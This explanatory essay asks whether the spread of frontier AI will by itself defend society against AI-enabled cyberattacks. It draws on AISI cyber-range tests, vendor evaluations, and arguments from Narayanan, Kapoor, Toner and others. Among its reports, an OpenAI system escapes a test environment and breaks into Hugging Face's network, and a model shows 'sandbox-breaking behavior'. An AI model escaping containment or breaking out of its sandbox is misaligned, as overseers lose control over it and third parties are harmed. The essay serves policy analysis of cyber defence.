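# Will the spread of frontier AI by itself give society adequate defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks?

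## What it would mean for the spread of AI to protect society

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or take control of other people's computers without their permission. Until recently, a serious attack took skilled people a lot of time. In tests, frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, can now do much of this work on their own. Open-weight models gain similar abilities some months later. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the models and nobody can recall them. Defenders can use the same abilities to search their own software for weaknesses before an intruder does. If defenders adopt the new tools as fast as attackers do, society may need no special measures. Governments, AI companies and security researchers disagree largely about whether defenders will keep up.

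### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw is a weakness in software, usually a coding mistake that makes a program behave in ways its makers didn't intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a patch is an update that fixes the flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, stresses that AI models do not create the flaws they find. Many flaws remained in widely used software for years because finding them took rare skill and a lot of time. Models reduce the skill and time needed for anyone who has access to them.

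Suppose a large bank and a small water utility use the same program to open and print documents. The program's maker learns of a flaw and releases a free patch to all its customers. The bank has a team that tests the patch overnight and installs it on every machine within the week. At the utility, one person looks after the computers alongside other duties. The program also runs on the control-room computer that staff use to watch the pumps, and installing the patch means restarting that computer, so the job waits two months for the next planned maintenance. During that time the flaw is public knowledge and the utility's computers still have it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in a forecast to 2027 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

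The pumps make the utility harder to defend. They are switched on and off by small devices called programmable logic controllers, which are a kind of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, told BCS, the professional body for computing, that much of this equipment was not designed with security in mind. A utility is also critical infrastructure, a service whose failure harms many people who had no say in how it managed its computers.

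Software makers can take on some of this work. If the document program ran on its maker's own servers, the maker would install the patch once for both the bank and the utility. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends cloud services partly for this reason. Customers still have to patch software they run themselves. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, scanned more than 130 of its products with AI models and found 75 issues. CyberScoop reported that the company fixed all the important ones in the products it hosts, and released patches for customers to install in the products they run on their own premises.

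### Spread and uptake

People who argue that AI will protect society by "diffusing" through it use the word for two different things. One is spread, in which a capability becomes available to more people through cheaper access or open-weight models. The other is uptake, in which organisations change their tools, staffing and routines to benefit from it. Whether the spread of AI gives society adequate defence depends on the gap between the two. In the example, the patch spread to the bank and the utility on the same day, but uptake took the bank a week and the utility two months.

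The gap between how quickly attackers and defenders adopt a technology is different from the offence-defence balance, which is how much each side gains from using it. A technology could favour defenders when both sides use it fully and still leave them worse off for years, if attackers adopt it in weeks and defenders take much longer. Evidence that AI is good at finding and fixing flaws is relevant to the balance, but it does not settle how long a water utility will take to benefit.

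Frontier AI is spreading quickly at present. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing flaws, and offered it to defenders it trusts. About two weeks later, it put models with comparable capabilities on general sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. That article leaves out the safeguards. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tightened the new models' default limits so much that they are less useful than their predecessor even for permitted security work. The mid-November release therefore spread much less than the full capability.

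Uptake is harder to measure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, including over half the population in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures count people who use AI for any purpose, so they probably overstate uptake in security, where an organisation has to change how it works. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology briefings, lists old infrastructure and a lack of AI skills among the obstacles to better cyber resilience. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and thought it almost certain that there would be a divide between systems that keep pace with the threat and a large proportion that do not.

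### What "by itself" and "adequate" mean

The spread of frontier AI protects society by itself if it does so without public funding, mandatory rules or deliberate limits on access. This definition allows companies to buy better tools, software makers to scan their own code, and customers to switch to safer suppliers. Free advice from existing agencies is also part of the starting conditions, because those agencies gave advice long before the current models arrived.

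The world of late 2026 does not meet this definition, because the companies with the strongest models already limit access. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards against cyber misuse and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. This is differential access, in which defenders get a capability earlier, or in fuller form, than everyone else. If attacks stay rare while such limits hold, the limits may be part of the reason, so the low number of attacks would be little evidence about whether the spread of AI protects society by itself.

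"Adequate" needs a definition too, and three tests give it one. The harm test asks whether expected harm from cyberattacks stays at or below its earlier level. Expected harm is roughly a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage when one does

Suppose that cheap AI triples the number of attempted attacks while better defences halve the chance that each one succeeds, and that the damage per success stays the same. Harm then rises by half (3 × ½ = 1.5), even though defences have improved. Early 2025 is a sensible baseline because no model could complete expert-level security tasks before April 2025, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. That evaluation comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

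The continuity test is whether essential services keep running. Total harm could fall, for instance because card fraud declines, in the same year that a city loses its water for a week. Passing this test depends partly on resilience, the ability to withstand, contain and recover from attacks. For example, a water utility that can work its pumps by hand may keep supplying water after an attack disables its computers.

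Society passes the coverage test only if the worst-protected operators are safe, not just the average one. If 95 of 100 utilities patch within a day and five never do, the average looks excellent, but an attacker who can easily check all 100 will find the five. The bank and the utility could both have access to the same excellent AI-written patches, and society would still fail the test if the utility didn't install them.

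### What models could do by December 2026

The most informative measurements come from simulated networks that AISI builds for testing. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model being tested starts with access to the network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology.

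Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model of February 2026, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete all 32. It failed on Cooling Tower then, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its ability with industrial equipment. By May, when AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the model had finished Cooling Tower too.

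AISI then spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy, working with the US security company SpecterOps. The network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research section, starting without login credentials. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI announced on 1 December that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts, shown here with the earlier ones.

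| Model | Simulated network | Attempts that reached the goal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | AISI |
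| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | Mathur |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | Mathur |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Mathur |

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any model on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but it never solved Zero Energy.

An attempted attack with AI costs little. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier. It reports that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight. A success may cost more than a single attempt, however, and DeepSeek's model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was already behind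 the frontier. On Zero Energy, every completed Astra run succeeded, so a success cost about as much as an attempt. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

All of these networks were easier targets than a well-run real one. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching and responding. A set-up error also put the models further inside than AISI intended, and they ran without the safeguards that limit the public versions. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results neither prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation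 nor show that a model could evade a capable security team.

This is more reassuring for the bank in the example, which has people watching its network day and night, than for a small utility with no security staff, whose situation is much closer to the simulations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The simulations therefore bear most directly on the coverage test.

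Tests on real software support the same conclusion and show the upper limit more clearly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level of the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence included working exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced security functions.

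That is a company's judgement of its own product, and an outside evaluator's results are somewhat more restrained. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular set the model 226 challenges on current software and devices. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though OpenAI and Irregular seem to define "hardened" differently. Irregular also found almost no change in skill at avoiding detection, with GPT-6 Astra at 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, which matters a good deal for organisations that monitor their systems.

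GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, raised the scores again without crossing that limit. In OpenAI's own test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and the 15 hardest of Irregular's challenges remained unsolved, as Infobae reported. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on finding flaws, and the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published ones, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is also a company's own benchmark, and defenders could use the ability as much as attackers.

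AISI has also tried to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates the length of security task, in expert working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the 8 months it had estimated in November 2025. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimate is uncertain for the longest tasks, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

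### The positions

Official bodies tend to see some merit in each view, though their statements are less definite than the views themselves. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes using AI to harden systems and speed up detection and response, so that defenders keep their advantage. The Northern Ireland Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* places the gains for attackers in the near term and the gains for defence in the future.

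Some people expect society to adapt largely unaided, because defenders can run the same models over their own systems first. They can cite Chichester of the NCSC, who said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that frontier models are already finding flaws before adversaries do. Others hold that the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability is foreseeable or shown at the frontier and when it becomes widely available, protects people only if governments and companies use it deliberately, by building resilience or limiting access. Still others expect organisations that patch slowly and have few security staff, some of which run water systems and hospitals, to stay exposed however good defensive tools become, because they lack the people or time to use them.

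## The case that wider access to AI strengthens defence without special measures

The argument for wider access is that defenders should gain more than attackers from an AI model that both use, because defenders control the system under attack. A software company can read its own source code and test a new version before any outsider has a copy. The people who run a network decide how it reacts when someone tries to break in. If so, society should become safer as access widens.

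### Testing software before attackers do

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that wider access to AI helps defenders, who can use it to search their own systems and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Google, for example, had added language models to its tools for testing open-source software and found possible security problems more effectively than with older methods. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that restrictions could backfire, because if AI companies made their models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose the tool while determined adversaries could train their own.

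Google's testing tools were fuzzers, which feed a program huge amounts of random input and watch for crashes, since a crash often reveals a flaw. To test a video player, for instance, researchers feed it millions of randomly generated video files. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan treat fuzzers as a precedent for AI. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers, plus deeper access to the software they were testing, and the security industry paid for most of the work. Fuzzers became a standard part of defence without any extraordinary government intervention.

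Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic give a similar history in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but they are now a critical part of protecting widely used open-source software.

The precedent of fuzzing shows that a freely available tool for finding flaws can mostly help defenders. Companies provided much of the money out of self-interest, and that kind of adjustment needs no special measures. However, a fuzzer only finds crashes. Attackers usually needed a skilled person to turn a crash into an exploit, while defenders only needed to fix the flaw.

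The security expert Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, saw the same advantage for defenders in AI. The security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper, public models, but turning a flaw into an attack was harder. Schneier expected this advantage to shrink as models improved.

Figures from Carlini and colleagues suggest that turning known software flaws into working exploits was already getting easier fast. When they had Claude Opus 4.6 try this with flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. About two months after that model's release, Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which walls off web pages from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's machine. Still,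 writing exploits held back many attackers with fuzzers, and it is much less of an obstacle to an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview.

Access to source code also gives defenders less of an advantage than it once did. Anyone can read the code of open-source programs, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could reverse-engineer closed-source programs and develop exploits for them.

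Carlini and colleagues expect that, in the long run, defenders will use models to fix flaws before new code ships. If a software maker searches every new version thoroughly with the best model, an attacker with a similar model should find little. But this doesn't protect the old code that people already run. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that had survived both fuzzing and human review since 2010. Defenders will get the full benefit only after software makers have searched or replaced most of the old code, which could take years. The benefit also goes first to organisations that write software, since a water utility, for example, can't search the source code of a document program it bought.

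### Repairing software for everyone at once

A utility may not have to find and fix flaws in its software itself, because the software's maker can do this for every customer. A few companies make most of the world's operating systems and browsers, so one repair can reach billions of users. Searching for flaws costs the maker the same however many customers it has. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other problems. For a product with a billion users, $20,000 is 0.002 cents per user. That excludes the cost of checking and fixing the flaws, but a large vendor can spread that cost across its customers too.

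This argument holds in the long run and, to some extent, today. People whose phones and browsers update automatically get AI-assisted security fixes with little or no effort, as do small organisations that rely on cloud services.

The case is much weaker for software that customers have to patch themselves, such as Palo Alto Networks products on their own premises. Customers may delay a patch because it needs a restart, and Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that an unreliable patch can cause the damage it was supposed to prevent. Lohn recommends funding for "live patching", which updates a system while it keeps running. Some applications no longer have anyone supporting them, and Carlini and colleagues advise companies to plan for critical flaws in these.

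Fast repair can make things worse for organisations that install patches late, because a published patch helps attackers locate the flaw. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits without human help when given only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it. Such exploits used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. If the utility waits two months to install a patch, it may face attackers who would never have found the flaw on their own.

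Murphy and Stone see a similar divide in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). They accept that AI may allow some well-equipped companies to formally verify all their software, which means proving mathematically that it behaves as specified. But they think most companies run old software, have too few security staff and patch slowly.

### Money, computing power and control of the network

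Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of the argument from scale. In a 2024 essay in favour of open models, he wrote that if everyone had similar generations of models, governments and institutions would be able to "check bad actors with less compute". He repeated the argument in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Police forces and armies have more weapons and better intelligence than criminals. With AI, he wrote, defenders will also have more computing power, so they will get more out of the same models and sometimes have better ones.

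Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives reasons to think that scale helps defenders in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. Models tend to improve with more data, so he expects the largest organisations to gain the most from automated defence, especially security companies that collect data from their clients' networks. He also thinks that AI is good at detecting intruders but poor at deception, which the most advanced attackers depend on.

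Lohn points out that defenders can run powerful AI on large servers, while an attacker inside someone else's network may have to keep computations small or send little data out to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also slow attackers down by locking accounts after several wrong passwords, throttling suspicious connections, or requiring a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts critical files. These measures take away some of the speed that AI gives attackers and put relatively little burden on defenders.

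Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to use such advantages in July 2026, when an OpenAI system escaped from a test environment and broke into the company's network. Maschmeyer writes that Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost instantly, with the help of AI agents. The attack was easy to notice because it involved 17,600 actions within four days. However, "almost instantly" may overstate the speed of detection, since the intruder was active for four days.

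Hugging Face then tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead. This is good evidence that wide access can help defenders, since safeguards meant to stop attackers hindered a defender. It is weaker evidence about organisations in general, because Hugging Face is an AI company, and most hospitals or councils could not have switched to another model and run it themselves in the middle of an attack.

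The argument from scale also depends on the largest actors being defenders. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, objected in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". Governments attack computers too, and some have a great deal of computing power. Maschmeyer is less worried because he expects government hackers to gain the least from automation. Their operations depend on staying hidden, and faster attacks are easier to detect.

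Having more money than criminals matters less if attacks are cheap. An attacker could also afford $20,000 to search a major operating system for vulnerabilities, and the attacks in AISI's simulations cost far less than that. Higher costs would not necessarily favour defenders either, because they have to secure large numbers of systems, while attackers need to succeed only once. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the growing cost of running the most capable models among the reasons AI may favour attackers.

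Lohn asks what would happen if AI made both cyberattack and cyberdefence much cheaper. Defenders might save more because they currently spend far more than attackers, but attackers could use their savings to attack more often.

Even if defenders have far more resources than attackers in total, those resources are unevenly distributed. A water utility can spend only its own budget, not Google's or the US government's, and an attacker can target the utility instead of Google. The argument that defenders' greater resources will protect them is therefore convincing for large institutions and the customers they protect directly, but it applies to the utility only if one of those institutions decides to help.

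### Demand for security, and the precedent of worms

Attacks cost money, so organisations can be expected to spend more on security as attacks become more common. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan write that internet worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another across a network, caused billions of dollars in damage. Software makers responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing their code automatically, getting better at patching and setting up bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. Society did not restrict access to computers or the internet. Companies had their own reasons to make these improvements, and the same could happen with AI.

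Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition did harm. They write that for a brief period "the attacker-defender balance was completely upset", and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government intervention to improve cybersecurity could plausibly have reduced the harm to people and businesses during that time.

If demand for security rises in response to attacks, the attacks have to come first. The worm precedent therefore suggests that society recovers, but that expected harm may exceed its earlier level for some time. The severity depends on the targets, since a shop whose website goes down loses sales, while a hospital that loses its computers may have to turn patients away.

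Investment in security also depends on who bears the losses and who can pay. A shop that loses sales has a direct reason to invest, but a water utility has a weaker one, because the customers who suffer when the water stops usually can't switch to a safer supplier. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended now and will be at real risk. Demand for security has not solved this problem in the decades since the first worms, so there is reason to doubt that it will quickly do so for AI-enabled attacks.

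Spending more does not guarantee better protection either. Maschmeyer argues that organisations manage cyber risk through slow, costly, bureaucratic procedures that put compliance ahead of practical security. He expects this to give attackers plenty of easy targets in the short term, particularly among small and medium-sized firms, which already struggle with ordinary threats.

### Who holds the view, and how firmly

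Several prominent people argue that defenders will have the advantage in the long run. No prominent writer seems to make the stronger claim that the spread of AI will protect everyone throughout the transition without special measures.

Zuckerberg comes closest to claiming without qualification that wider access strengthens defence. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that if only one person had a "cybersecurity superintelligence", an AI far better than any human at security, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, all systems would become more secure than they are today, because the AI would help to "harden and update every system". He says that open-source software has proven more secure because more people can find its flaws, and that giving individuals these capabilities is how society secures the "long tail" of less prominent systems. His argument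 depends on everyone who has the AI using it on their own systems, and whether trailing-edge organisations would do so is disputed.

Zuckerberg's timescale is long, however. He expects AI to make systems more secure "over time", and says this will be "definitively true" once AI makes most of the world's code verifiably secure. For the near term, he proposes that AI companies commit significant technical resources to helping the government harden critical infrastructure and share unfinished versions of new models with it. He also accepts that the government may need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems, which is a form of differential access. He disagrees with supporters of tighter limits mainly about delaying public releases, and says even a month's delay could put American leadership in AI at risk.

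Meta has a commercial interest in this position. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), the company's return to open models may be partly an attempt to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta trained its new Glimmer models on the outputs of Muse Spark, a larger model that remains proprietary. Meta's releases therefore don't give everyone access to the same capability, which was the condition Zuckerberg set in 2024.

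Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic also expect that powerful models will "eventually" benefit defenders more than attackers and lead to more secure software. But they warn that the transition "will be fraught", and that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies aren't careful about how they release models. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. It aimed to give defenders a "durable advantage" and did not rely on wider access alone to produce one.

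Anthropic has commercial interests too. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, said that the company's caution might be justified but had elements of a publicity stunt. It also predicted that defenders would gain the upper hand in the long term, as flaws become easy to identify.

Academic writers are no more confident about the transition. Maschmeyer foresees a potential "golden age for cyber defense", but says that it will not come by itself and wants governments to support the adoption of defensive AI. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. In his policy brief, he concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI favours. Defenders could gain more if AI does their routine work reliably and they keep up with newly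 discovered flaws, but the CSET summary calls this advantage "far from guaranteed".

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose heavy restrictions on AI companies, but they don't think society will adapt unaided. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because organisations need time to build products and change how they work. An attacker, however, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Since defenders do need to, the slow adoption that protects workers from sudden job losses could leave hospitals and schools exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue for public investment in resilience, and write that such efforts "are not automatic".

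## The case for using the delay deliberately, through resilience or limits on access

Most people who expect AI to favour defenders in the long run also expect a dangerous transition. Supporters of deliberate action argue that society can prepare for it, because freely available models take months to match the strongest ones, and in that time society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments and companies can use the delay to strengthen likely targets, hold the capability back a little longer, or give it to defenders first. If they don't, a water utility will be as exposed at the end of the delay as it was at the beginning.

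### The adaptation buffer

The name for this interval comes from Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner was then director of strategy at CSET and had sat on OpenAI's board. She accepts the premises of an argument common among people who worry about AI safety: advanced AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new disease, enough people want to do such things that some will try, society cannot yet reliably stop them, and one success could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that the only way to manage the risk is to keep such models out of general circulation.

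Her objection rests on the fact that the cost of matching a level of performance someone has already reached falls quickly as chips and training methods improve, even while the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

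It is therefore fairly manageable for a government to limit who can train the very best models. It has to watch a small number of companies with clusters that may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and export controls on chips can help. Keeping everyone from having a model that helps a novice attack the power grid gets harder every year, and Toner writes that export controls are useless against someone with eight graphics chips in a basement. Cyberattacks pose this second problem, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the target.

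Toner expects an indefinite ban on models above a fixed level of capability to become more invasive and less effective over time. She compares it to what would happen to nuclear controls if engineers kept finding ways to build a bomb with less uranium, at lower enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

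Toner sees two ways to lengthen the adaptation buffer. Better forecasts and tests start it earlier by showing sooner that a capability is coming. Limited delays in release make it end later. She favours such delays, including companies' existing practice of keeping their newest models private for some time before open equivalents appear. She objects to restriction as a permanent solution, so her position leaves room for some limits on access.

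Forecasts of AI capabilities have a mixed record. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, cites researchers who predicted in early 2025, from the trend on the software engineering test SWE-bench Verified, that the best score would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. That was a good forecast, but a coding score is easier to extrapolate than the ability to break into a particular kind of network. AISI, which tests that ability far more directly, expected no model released in 2026 to solve its Zero Energy network, but two did.

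Discoveries of real flaws also rose abruptly. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, reports of AI-discovered flaws stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025, and then Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found over 500 in open-source software. A water regulator could probably learn from forecasts of this quality that trouble is coming, but not in which season.

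Toner suggests a very large programme to teach operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face and help them rework their security. She would reward companies for building new defensive tools with the best models, so that widely used security software includes the new capabilities before attackers get them. She also wants plans for economy-wide response and recovery after a major attack. She calls these proposals a sketch because she is not an expert in cybersecurity.

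Much of that list needs no AI. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Helen Toner objected to treating misuse as a contest between AI for attack and AI for defence, which she thought was only a small part of the picture. Many measures against hackers or terrorists involve hospitals, police work and old equipment, and governments could start on those without waiting for a better model.

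Toner also describes how the strategy could fail. The buffer may be too short, or the work too hard, for example if it is extremely difficult to change how critical infrastructure providers handle security. Someone may invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving defenders no buffer for that improvement. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances".

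She also warns against taking comfort from the idea. Making the most of the buffer for any one threat would take "multiple ambitious, large-scale projects with a real sense of urgency". The buffer is only the time before attackers gain a capability. If the bank spends five months of it searching its systems while the utility waits for its next planned maintenance, only the bank becomes safer.

### Reducing harm at each step of an attack

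Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use the delay. They distinguish two kinds of response to a dangerous capability. The first changes which models exist or who can use them, for instance by training a model to refuse certain requests. The second, which they call adaptation, changes the rest of society so that the same capability, equally widespread, does less harm. They compare this with climate policy, in which governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

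"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation acts on the last three links and has three forms. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops the use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage when it does succeed.

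In one example, Bernardi and colleagues consider a small terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The attack would first take a service offline or break equipment, and the wider effects could include deaths, economic damage and threats to national security. To avoid such attacks, governments could agree to track and prosecute attackers across borders, and get better at detecting intruders in infrastructure networks. Defence could include AI that finds and patches flaws, and networks through which organisations share warnings. The suggested remedies are compensation, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting an electricity grid.

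Each of the three forms reduces one factor in expected harm. Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy reduces the average damage. Because the factors multiply, moderate reductions in each can together offset a large increase in attempts. Suppose AI would triple the number of attempts, but avoidance limits the rise to a doubling. If defence then cuts the chance of success by 30% and remedy cuts the damage by 30%, expected harm comes to 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98 of its earlier level. Any one of these measures alone would leave expected harm at least twice its earlier level.

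This is a useful correction to the debate about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which mostly concerns the middle factor. A utility that can run its pumps by hand reduces the damage from an attack whatever models exist. Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as an aid to finding possible measures, but they make no claim about how well any particular one works, so each still needs testing.

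For that they propose a three-step cycle. Society identifies and assesses the risks from advanced AI, does the same for possible responses, then puts the best responses in place and measures the results, which leads back to the first step. As an example of early government action, they cite DARPA, the US military's research agency, and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. The two agencies anticipated the spread of AI that can find software flaws, and invested in hardening infrastructure through a competition called the AI Cyber Challenge.

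Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep this cycle going, which is broader than an organisation's ability to withstand an attack. They warn that even when some groups understand the risks well, good responses may never be put into practice because other groups don't share that understanding, institutions lack money or skills, or countries fail to coordinate. For example, society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

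They accept that some adaptation happens spontaneously, but say that it usually benefits from deliberate planning and effort. For example, pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, not only because people took more care. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter post from AI Resilience, Bernardi adds that road deaths rose with the number of vehicles until around 1970, then fell even though the number of vehicles kept growing. He credits crumple zones, seatbelts, airbags, campaigns, and speed limit enforcement, among other things.

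The example of road safety supports deliberate action, though it is not entirely encouraging. Road deaths rose for most of seventy years before society brought them under control. Road safety is also an easier problem than cyber defence, because hardly anyone is trying to cause a crash, whereas an attacker who finds one method blocked will look for another.

### Investment and planning

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend much the same remedy. They want AI-assisted red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses as well as technology companies. They also want bug bounties to cover more than technology companies' products. They call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient on their own.

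Kapoor and Narayanan's essay helps explain why governments haven't already done this. Resilience needs many decision-makers to work together. A government has to pass laws, allocate money, coordinate its agencies, build early-warning systems and get information quickly to thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US federal government is poor at this after decades of accumulating veto points and procedures. They found little federal action even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing.

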